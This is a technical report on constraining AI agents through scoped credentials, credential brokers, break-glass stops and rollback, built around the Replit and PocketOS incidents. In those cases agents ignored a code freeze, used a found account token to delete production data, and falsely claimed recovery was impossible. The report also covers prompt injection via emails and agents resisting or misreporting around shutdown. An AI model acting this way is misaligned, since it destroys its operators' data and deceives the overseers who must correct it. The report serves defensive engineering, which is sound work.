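# Limiting AI agents with scoped credentials, brokered tools, emergency stops and rollback

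## What an agent's credentials allow and how they are limited

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions in other systems. For example, it can open a company's accounting service, correct an invoice and email it to the customer, whereas a chatbot can only draft the correction. What an agent can do depends on its tools, which are the functions its software lets the model call, and on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of permission. Engineers can limit an agent in four ways: give it credentials that permit little, put a checking program between it and the services it uses, stop it during a run, and undo its changes.

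In a simple example, a furniture wholesaler has billed a customer for twelve chairs but delivered ten, and an accounts clerk asks an agent to correct invoice 1047. The agent has to read the customer's complaint in the clerk's mailbox, find the invoice in the accounting service, change one quantity and send the customer a new copy. The accounting service can also delete invoices, pay refunds and change the bank account printed on every bill, none of which the task requires.

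### How a service checks a request

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a standard for letting one program act on a person's behalf, lists the problems with sharing a password, which would be the simplest way to give the agent the clerk's access. The program has to store the password, and it gets overly broad access with no time limit. The owner can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program as well. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope (the resources and actions it permits) and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a customer lets a printing service access her photos without giving it her password. She approves the access at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service its own token.

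A clerk logs in to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and approves an agent's request to edit invoices. The server sends a token to the agent's software, which attaches it to every request it makes to the accounting service. The accounting service checks that the token is genuine, either by looking it up or by verifying a signature. It also checks that the token has not expired, that nobody has revoked it (declared it invalid early), and that its scope covers the action. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines the error "invalid_token" for an expired or revoked token and "insufficient_scope" for a token that permits too little. If the agent tries to pay a refund with a token for editing invoices, the service refuses the request and returns "insufficient_scope".

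These are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a copy works as well as the original. A copy might sit in a log file or in a message the agent pasted. A thief can use it only until it expires. The example token in the standard lasts an hour, so if the agent needs four minutes to correct the invoice, the token still permits edits for another 56. Servers may also issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. An agent that holds a refresh token can keep renewing its access.

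Scopes are also coarse, and each service defines its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an ordinary scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. The wholesaler would like to permit "change the quantity on invoice 1047", but the accounting service probably offers something closer to "write invoices", which covers every invoice of every customer. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured details of a single transaction, but it helps only where the service supports it.

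### Why agents hold more than they need

Often nobody has chosen a scope for an agent's credentials. An agent that runs on a clerk's computer, under the clerk's account, can usually use whatever the clerk can use, including open browser sessions, saved passwords and files that contain keys. An agent that a company runs as part of an application tends to hold the application's API key, a fixed secret string that commonly gives access to a whole account.

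*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login and identity standards, describes agents that impersonate their users. When an agent does this, the service's log records the agent's edits as the user's, and an investigator cannot tell the two apart. South recommends tokens that name both the person who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it.

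Convenience is a major reason agents are given broad permissions. Whoever sets up the agent does not know which tools next week's task will need, and refused requests lead to complaints. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical but familiar example. An organisation wants its procurement agent to work without friction, so it grants the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can alter contracts and approve payments under a trusted name without setting off an alert. South concedes that permissions are hard to keep narrow when they are granted in advance to a flexible agent.

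### Why an agent is harder to contain than a script

Ordinary software also runs with excessive permissions, but this is tolerable in a conventional script for correcting invoices because its programmer fixed its actions. The script takes an invoice number and a quantity and calls one function, and a reviewer can read the code and list every kind of request it can send. An agent chooses its requests while it runs, based on the model's interpretation of the task, the tool descriptions and the result of the last call.

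When an agent handles a customer's emailed complaint for a clerk, the email reaches the model in the same stream of text as the clerk's instructions. Suppose the email ends with a line telling any AI assistant to change the bank account on all open invoices. Planting text in what an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions is called prompt injection. Training makes models less likely to obey such text but, as Surapani and colleagues observe, does not guarantee that they won't. If the agent obeys and its token covers invoices in general, the accounting service will make the change, because the token is valid and has sufficient scope.

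Security engineers knew the pattern long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it even though the user had no permission to write to it. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not indicate which it was using for which file. He wanted each request to carry its own permission for one specific file, so that the user's output could go only where the user was allowed to write.

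Surapani and colleagues describe the same failure in an agent that a user has authorised to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only restriction, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The attacker only has to send an email, whereas the user in Hardy's example had to type the file name into a command.

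An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause restarts. Limiting what the credential permits works the same way whether the model was deceived or made a bad decision on its own.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data services, adds another set of permissions to watch. A program called an MCP server lists tools, such as "find invoice" and "edit invoice", with descriptions for the model to read. The model produces a structured call, and the server carries it out. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. According to South, the first design of the protocol had no authentication.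 Its developers later adopted OAuth for the link between the agent's software and the MCP server. In October 2025, the link from the MCP server to the accounting service still relied largely on custom code. The wholesaler could therefore give its agent a narrow token for the MCP server while the server itself holds an administrator's key to the accounts.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

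Most of the rules engineers apply to limiting an agent's credentials come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight design principles for controlling what programs can reach. One of these is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

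Surapani and colleagues separate several levels at which the rule applies to agents. The clerk's agent should have only the relevant tools in its list, and should be able to use each one only at a step that requires it. Its calls should accept only invoice 1047 as an argument. The data that comes back should also be limited, and the software can remove bank details before the model reads it. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, it should pass on less authority than it has, which engineers call attenuation.

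Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority," as Saltzer and Schroeder wrote. They meant this to cover start-up, shutdown, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. For an agent, it means that every action with an effect is checked. They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. The six agencies describe this fault in a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who compromises one of its components can keep using the old approval to reach account-management functions.

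Two of the other principles are relevant to agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule allows it. If the wholesaler forgets something when listing what the agent may do, the agent fails at its task and the clerk notices, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions goes unnoticed until the agent takes that action. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves closer review.

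### The four limits in the order in which they act

A credential's scope is set before the agent runs. The clerk, or software acting for the clerk, requests a short-lived token limited to invoice editing. This works only if someone can predict what the task needs and the service offers a scope that roughly matches. The agent must also have no access to a broader credential, such as an administrator's password in a file on the same machine.

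A broker is a trusted program between the agent and a service that checks each request and supplies the credential for it, so the agent never needs to hold the credential. The broker can also compare each request with the task. If the task is to edit invoice 1047, the broker can refuse an edit to invoice 1048 even if the token's scope allows it. This requires complete mediation, which means that every request must go through the broker. If the agent can reach the accounting service directly with a credential from elsewhere, it can avoid the broker's checks. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the service is harder to bypass but often has only the identity of the credential's holder to work with. An instruction in the prompt to edit only invoice 1047 cannot replace the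 broker, because it relies on the same model that may have gone wrong to follow it.

Session termination ends an agent's run together with the permissions it was using. A person or monitoring program has to notice the trouble in time, and the control has to work without the agent's cooperation. If the process stops but its token stays valid, another program with a copy of the token can still edit invoices. Revocation can also fail once the authority has spread to other tasks and agents. Stopping at the wrong moment can cause problems too. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may badly disrupt the work. Similarly, an agent that stops after changing an invoice but before sending the new copy leaves the wholesaler and the customer with different figures.

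Rollback returns the accounts to an earlier state after a change. It needs a reliable record of what the agent did and a checkpoint, a state saved before the change, that the agent's own credentials cannot delete. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot undo some effects. The wholesaler can restore invoice 1047 in its own database, but the customer has already received the wrong copy by email. The wholesaler can then only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone, such as sending a second email with the right figures. The commit point is the last moment at which a system can still withhold an effect, and for the email that point passed when the agent sent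 it.

### Break-glass, and who holds the power to stop

Engineers often use the term "break-glass" for emergency powers over computer systems. *Healthcare fail open vs fail closed* (2013), a post on a health-care security blog, explains that the term refers to the glass over a fire-alarm button or extinguisher, which keeps people away in normal times but which anyone can smash in a fire. The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from three trade associations, uses the term as hospital computing did, for emergency access to medical systems when the normal login fails.

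*How to break access control in a controlled manner* describes an override procedure that Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues designed in 2006 for the patient records of a university hospital in Porto, where more than 500 doctors used the system daily. A doctor who asks for a record without permission gets a warning instead of a refusal. The screen freezes until the doctor either gives up or selects a reason for going ahead. The system then opens the record, notifies the doctor's superior and logs everything. The designers worried that managers might receive too many notifications to read. A Norwegian study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* suggests that they were right to worry. Staff in that study used self-authorisation routinely rather than only in emergencies, opening about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

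A break-glass procedure for agents lets someone terminate an agent's session. The organisation prepares it in advance, keeps it outside the ordinary controls, and logs and reviews its use. It removes access that the rules had granted, whereas the hospital procedure opens access that the rules would deny. Preparation matters just as much, since a person who has to stop an agent in the middle of the night needs a working login and needs to know which tokens to revoke.

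The agent must not have control over its own emergency stop or hold the credentials behind it. An agent that can switch off the stop control can keep itself running by mistake or by following instructions injected into an email. The agencies' guidance also warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. An administrator's login that can revoke tokens can often issue them too, so an agent that holds it could widen its own scope or shut down other people's agents.

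Saltzer and Schroeder described machines in which a special processor register held the limits of the memory that the current program could use. If any running program could load that register with values of its choice, they wrote, "there would be no protection", so only a supervisor program could change it. For the same reason, an agent's stop control and token settings belong under a separate account. An administrator who can revoke the agent's tokens can easily undo this separation without meaning to, by running the agent from her own account. The agent can then reach her administrative credentials along with everything else of hers, and she has to move either the agent or those credentials to another account before she can rely on the stop control.

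## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

In July 2025 an agent on the coding service Replit used access it already had to delete the live database of SaaStr, a company that runs a community for software founders. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor found a credential on a programmer's machine and used it to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. No attacker was involved in either case, and both companies eventually got their data back.

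Programmers normally keep a production copy of a system for customers and a separate development or staging copy for trying out changes. A mistake in the development or staging copy does little harm as long as that copy has its own database. Both agents were doing development work when they deleted production data.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was building an app by "vibe coding", in which a person describes what they want and an agent writes and runs the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) dates his first blog post about it to 12 July. By SaaStr's account, he had spent more than 100 hours on the app over nine days when the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

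Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, all sent as messages to the model. The agent could still run commands and write to the database throughout, and SaaStr complains that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr also admits it had not realised that the app used a single database for development and live data, so the agent's ordinary development access was enough to delete the live records.

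80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked". Projects commonly use a script of that name to make a database's structure match the code, and such a script can drop whole tables, so the command is a plausible cause of the loss. The agent's claim that it panicked is much weaker evidence, because a model asked to account for an earlier action writes something that fits the conversation, whether or not it describes what produced the action.

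Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the main facts. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible." He promised a refund and a postmortem. The record counts and the eleven warnings come only from Lemkin's side.

### How Lemkin got the data back

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback could not restore it. Lemkin tried anyway, and wrote in a post copied by LatestLY, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) describes this as a manual recovery, while a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026) that the data came back through checkpoints. Both descriptions can be right if Lemkin started the restore without the agent's help.

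The spokesperson also said that the agent had hallucinated, or made up, the claim about rollback. Users could already read in Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quotes, that a rollback covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject.

Soto (2025) explains in *Replit App History* how the restore worked. Replit had launched the feature that May, two months before the deletion. Neon, the company that hosts the databases, keeps a history of every change, typically for up to seven days. To return to a checkpoint, Replit asks Neon for a branch, a second database that starts from the state at the checkpoint's exact time. The branch shares its unchanged data with the original and stores only later changes, so Neon can create it almost instantly. The user can try the app on the branch without touching the live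 database. If the user decides to restore, Replit makes the branch the new live database and returns the code and the agent's memory to the same moment.

The history survived because Neon records a command that empties a database like any other change. Neon keeps that record for a limited time, so if Lemkin had believed the agent for a week or so, recovery could have become impossible, as the agent had falsely claimed it already was.

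### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced that Replit would give each app separate development and production databases automatically, improve rollback, add a planning-only mode in which the agent discusses changes without making them, and have the agent search Replit's documentation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separate databases launched as a beta feature.

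Separating the databases matters most because it puts the live data out of the agent's reach regardless of the model's reasoning about its task. The planning mode does less because, as SaaStr points out, it gives people a safe way to talk to the agent during a freeze but doesn't seem to enforce the freeze.

The separation also has a gap. Replit now lets the agent edit only the development database, but when the user publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to production, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent drops a table in development, the next publication can still delete live data. Publishing is the commit point for such a change, so somebody should read the list of changes at that step.

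Rollback has also become more selective. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, it now leaves the database alone unless the user ticks an extra option, which restores only the development database. Users restore the production database through a separate tool. This prevents someone undoing a bad code change from also erasing customers' newer records, but a user in Lemkin's position would have to know that the separate tool exists.

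### PocketOS: a token made for another job

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on Saturday 25 April 2026. He says the deletion happened the previous afternoon. Some reports, including Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), date it to "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

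Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was on a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. This required a Railway token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says he had created the token to add and remove custom domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, which specified the `volumeDelete` operation and a volume ID, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

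In Railway's own version of events, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same request and confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine. The token was valid and had access to the whole account, so Railway's API carried out the request as it would have for any script. Crane is the only source for the token's original purpose and the nine seconds, though Railway has not contested either.

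When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. It also listed the rules it had broken, and Crane treats the list as a confession. However, the rule it quoted bans destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and a request to a hosting company is not a git command. A sensible employee would have understood that the rule also covered databases, even though its literal wording did not.

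### The outage and the recovery

Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, so PocketOS lost access to those too. Its newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe kept billing businesses that had signed up during the missing three months, although the restored database had no accounts for them.

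More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got it done within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also gives 30 minutes, but counts from when he connected with Crane. Crane's earlier post quotes a reply from Cooper, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible", so Cooper knew something about the trouble before that half hour began. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days after the deletion.

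Crane had written that the backups were gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, in case hardware or a data centre fails. The difference hardly mattered to PocketOS that weekend, because it couldn't restore the data itself and depended on Railway's staff to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the eventual recovery as apparently complete.

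### Which token would have prevented the deletion

Railway offers four kinds of API credential, which Abdelwahab lists from broadest to narrowest. Railway's *Public API* describes what each can access. A workspace is roughly a team's area, a project is one application, and an environment is one copy of that application, such as staging or production.

| Credential | What it reaches | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
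|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | No. The agent found one of these |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Only if production was in a different workspace |
| Project token | One environment of one project | Yes for a staging token, probably not for a production token |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user approves for an outside application | Depends on the projects and the access level the user chose |

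The account, workspace and project tokens differ in which resources the holder can touch, but none of them limits what the holder can do to those resources. The token in the PocketOS case was for managing domains, presumably including those of the live service, so it needed access to production. Even if Crane had picked the narrowest token that could do the job, a project token for the production environment, the agent could probably still have deleted the production volume. A token that permitted only domain changes would have prevented the deletion in every environment.

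A project token for staging would have been enough for the agent's task, and with only that token, the agent should not have been able to touch production. However, the deletion request named a volume but no environment, and the agent's explanation raises the possibility that staging and production shared the volume's ID. The protection would therefore have depended on Railway checking which environments this operation would affect.

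Limiting the token to specific resources would still have been worthwhile, because an account token gives access to every project its owner can reach. The agent could have deleted far more than one volume.

Tokens limited to specific actions already existed before the PocketOS deletion. Two years earlier, DigitalOcean (2024), another hosting company, had replaced the choice between read-only and full access with custom scopes, which can limit a token to, for example, creating servers or updating firewalls.

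Railway's OAuth option comes closest to this. Railway (2026) introduced it that January so that users could grant permissions to outside platforms by clicking a button. Previously, according to the announcement, they had to create a token by hand and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". As of August 2026, Railway's guide for agents lists three access levels (viewer, member and admin) for the workspaces or projects that a user selects. These levels restrict actions, but much more coarsely than a permission such as "manage domains" would. The access tokens also expire after an hour. But Railway built the option for applications that act for other people, so someone who wanted a key for their own command-line tool had little reason to look there.

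### The dispute over the token

Crane's main complaint is that the screen where he created the token gave no warning that the token could delete volumes. If he had known, he says, "we would never have stored it", a line that heise online's *AI agent deletes data* also quotes. He also claims that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that each is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited administrator access.

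Crane is right about operations but wrong about the rest. An August 2025 version of Railway's *Public API Reference* already described tokens limited to one team and told users not to share tokens that give access to a whole account. Crane could have chosen a narrower token, though no API token would have limited its holder to managing domains.

Railway largely concedes the point about the missing warning. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but the screen "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed. Crane was not the only confused customer. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a support thread from before the deletion, jjao could not get a workspace token to work and learned that the resources in question required an account token. jjao had not known that workspace tokens were a separate kind. Such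 advice is correct, but people who follow it end up with the most powerful kind of token on their disks.

Crane's critics reply that he should not have left the token there. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one user wrote that people would be fine as long as they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The criticism has some force, since this was a bearer token in a file that the agent could read. Even if the token had been as limited as he believed, an agent could have used it to take his customers' sites offline by removing their domains. He could have deleted the token when the domain work was finished, or kept it with a broker instead of on the agent's disk.

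But customers following this advice would have to remember every key on every machine, and Crane could have followed it without learning how dangerous this key was. Other users in the same thread called the scope of Railway's command-line tokens "pretty dangerous" and asked for narrower keys. Railway seems more responsible than Crane because it could correct the token screen once for all its customers, though Crane also made a mistake.

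Crane also blames Cursor, which had advertised guardrails that could stop commands that might destroy production environments. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, so only Crane's side is public on that point.

### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API did not

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but only if they deleted it in the dashboard. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes the steps. The deletion first joins a list of staged changes and has no effect until the user deploys them. Railway's server then checks that the user is an administrator and prompts for a second login factor if the user has set one up. A background program marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If someone cancels in that time, the program removes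 the mark and restores the volume; otherwise, Railway permanently destroys the data.

The delay applied only to deletions that went through this chain of steps. In the code Abdelwahab published, the function that removes volumes deletes them immediately if the delay is switched off, or if the request lacks a user or a staged change. A `volumeDelete` request to the API involved no staging, second login factor or delay. Abdelwahab explains that testing and deployment scripts had long relied on being able to authenticate, request an operation and have it carried out. Cooper said the agent had used a "legacy endpoint" that had never received the delay.

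Railway's staff knew about this difference before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used `volumeDelete` to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the wrong one, which held production data. An employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* also warned that the operation was permanent. The employee did not mention disaster backups, and the thread ends without a recovery. Railway did recover PocketOS's data after Crane had complained in public and reached the chief executive, but other customers would be unwise to rely on the same treatment.

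A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours as well. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups. With these delays, the agent could still have made the same mistake with the same token, but Crane could have reversed it that afternoon. This moves the commit point from the request to two days later, by which time a person has probably noticed.

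The delay works only if whoever requested the deletion cannot also cut it short. In the simplified code from Abdelwahab's article, a cancellation ends the wait and saves the volume, but any other change of instruction also ends the wait, and the program then destroys the data. The right to send such a change therefore needs as much protection as the right to delete did before.

Railway changed less about tokens. Abdelwahab promised to review the screen where users create them, and he recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, where the user picks the workspaces and projects, the tokens are short-lived, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. An agent connected this way can still read an old account token in a file and send it straight to the API, as Cursor's agent did, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he concludes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".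 The August guide urges users to choose the narrowest token that does the job, but it lists the same account, workspace and project tokens, and still none can be limited to particular actions.

### What the delay does not cover

Two customers ran into limits of the new protection within weeks. One, muckenhammer-create (2026), had replaced a database volume on 7 May and asked for help in *Production Data Loss*. The reply was that the 48-hour protection applies to deleted volumes. If the customer had instead wiped the volume, which empties it but leaves it in place, there was "no path forward".

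In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the other customer, docrocket-mad, reported losing bookings and financial records to a command run in the database program Postgres. The customer cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for the disaster backups. The thread's accepted answer was that the two cases differed. PocketOS's agent had deleted a piece of Railway's infrastructure, but this customer's volume was intact and the database had executed a valid command from its user. Railway could not undo that without backups that the customer had set up. The customer accepted this but said the post had arguably given the impression that Railway "protects against more than it does".

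The command in docrocket-mad's case resembles what happened at SaaStr more than at PocketOS. Replit could reverse a destructive command inside the database because Neon recorded every change to the data. Railway's delay applies only to removing the disk, so it doesn't protect against an agent that uses an ordinary database password to empty every table.

### Backups within reach of the same credential

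The risk of losing the backups along with the volume was also publicly known. Before the PocketOS deletion, tlonny wrote on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, that the team often wiped test volumes and feared accidentally wiping production and losing its backups too. Railway's *Backups* documentation lists the loss of backups when a volume is wiped among the feature's known limitations.

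Railway's backups depend on the volume because each one stores only the data that the volume and the other backups don't already hold, which makes them quick and cheap. They work well for recovering from a bad update that corrupts some records. Crane was right to demand that Railway keep backups somewhere other than the volume they protect, but a separate disk is not enough if one token grants control of both. Railway's API has operations for deleting volumes and backups, so an agent with an account token could, in principle, call both.

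Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends two further layers. One is a continuous archive of the database's changes, which lets a customer restore the database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks. This would have suited docrocket-mad, but a customer has to switch it on before the accident. The other is a regular export of the whole database to storage elsewhere. Railway says only these exports survive the deletion of a volume or project. It also tells customers to practise a restore and record how long it took and the age of the copy, which would have been three months at PocketOS.

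The guide's example has the customer create storage for the exports inside the same Railway project, where an account token could presumably reach it. The instructions also allow for storage at another company, which is safer. The program that uploads the exports should then have a credential that can add new files but cannot delete or overwrite old ones, and no machine where an agent works should hold a key to the account that can delete them.

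## Credential brokers: the CB4A proposal and systems in use

At PocketOS, a credential broker could have kept the Railway token off the programmer's machine. Some brokers check an agent's request and give the agent a token that expires within minutes. Others add the credential to the request and forward it to the service, so the agent never holds the credential.

Without a broker, keys tend to end up in many places. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a group of health-care agents, describes an audit that found keys in start-up scripts, project folders and settings files that anyone on the machine could read. Many keys are also long-lived. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

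### Hartman's proposal

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) sets out a detailed design for a broker. Kenneth Hartman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published it on 29 March as an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also publishes the OAuth standards. Hartman submitted the draft as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It expired on 30 September 2026, and no renewed version appears to have followed. Hartman reports no implementation or test of the design.

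CB4A also has many rivals. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman counts more than 20 individual drafts on agent identity and authorisation. Sweeney published another in July, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026).

Hartman splits the broker into two programs. The policy decision point approves or refuses each request but has no access to credentials, so an attacker who takes it over gets none. The credential delivery point takes credentials from an encrypted store, called a vault, but acts only on approvals that the policy decision point has signed.

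This separation gives less protection than it seems to. An attacker who controls both an agent and the policy decision point can sign approvals for whatever the agent requests, and the delivery point will issue the tokens. An attacker who controls the delivery point can read the vault without any approval.

### Invoice 1047 through the broker

To change the quantity on invoice 1047 from twelve chairs to ten, the furniture wholesaler's agent would first have to prove which program it is. Hartman uses SPIRE, existing software that checks which process is running on which machine and issues that process a certificate, valid for an hour by default.

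The agent then sends the broker a signed form, which Hartman calls a task request envelope. The form lists the accounting service, the action (update an invoice), the resource (invoice 1047), the scope and a lifetime of, say, 60 seconds. It also contains a reference to the clerk's instruction and a one-sentence justification.

The policy decision point checks the agent's identity, whether its rules allow the requested service, action and scope, and whether the request fits the agent's past behaviour. It must ignore the agent's written justification for the request, since a hijacked agent could write whatever sounds most persuasive. Hartman's proposal keeps the justification only for investigators. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically and sends riskier ones to a person, who must pass a second login check to approve destructive or administrative actions.

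After approval, the delivery point uses the wholesaler's stored credential to get a new token from the accounting service and passes it to the agent. The agent sends its edit directly to the accounting service, which checks the token like any other and needs no information about the broker. Nobody can renew the token. To send the customer the new copy, the agent must separately request access to email.

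The broker logs each step, including the agent's identity, the decision, the approver, and the token's scope and lifetime. Neither half of the broker can alter old entries. Each entry is linked mathematically to the one before, so investigators can detect tampering. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no credentials.

The procedure has a gap because the agent writes the invoice number on the form. If the rules let this agent edit invoices, a request for invoice 1048 will probably pass too. Hartman wants brokers to watch for requests that don't match the task, but he doesn't specify where the broker would get a trustworthy description of the task. The clerk's software could supply one by registering the invoice number with the broker before the agent reads any emails.

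Hartman lists eleven threats to the design. Attackers might take over the broker, steal a token, tamper with the log, impersonate an approver or hide commands in the values that the policy rules process. A hijacked agent might invent a justification, word its requests so that they pass automatically, or bypass the broker. Someone who controls several agents could combine permissions that are harmless separately. Services might keep accepting a token after the broker has revoked it, and staff under pressure might build unofficial shortcuts. Hartman considers only the invented justification fully solved, provided that brokers ignore it.

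### Issuing a token or attaching the credential

Hartman recommends issuing short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them. Otherwise, the broker acts as a proxy, relaying the agent's requests and attaching the credential to them. As a last resort, the broker can give the agent a long-lived key and schedule its revocation, but the key stays valid indefinitely if the revocation fails.

| | Issuing a short-lived token | Attaching the credential |
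|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | A real token that soon expires | No credential, or a placeholder |
| What the broker sees | The request for a token, but not the edit | The edit and the service's reply |
| What the accounting service receives | The new token, from the agent | The stored credential, from the broker |
| What a hijacker can do | Use the token until it expires, possibly from another machine | Send requests through the broker while the agent has access |

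An agent that holds a real token, even for a minute, can have it stolen. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a way to obtain temporary cloud credentials from an Amazon agent runtime. Amazon has since fixed the flaw. Hartman's defence against theft is to tie each token to a secret key that the agent generates. The agent signs every request with that key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. But the service has to support such signatures, and Hartman concedes that a thief who copies both can still get in.

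The broker can also record much less when it issues tokens. Hartman's log format has an entry for the use of a credential, but the agent in the invoice example contacts the accounting service directly. The broker can record that it issued a token for editing invoices, but finding out which invoice the agent edited requires the accounting service's own log.

Hartman prefers tokens mainly because they avoid an extra stop on every request. He lists a single point of failure as a drawback of proxies only, but a broker that issues 60-second tokens is one too. If it fails, his rules stop it from issuing new tokens, and the agents lose access within about a minute.

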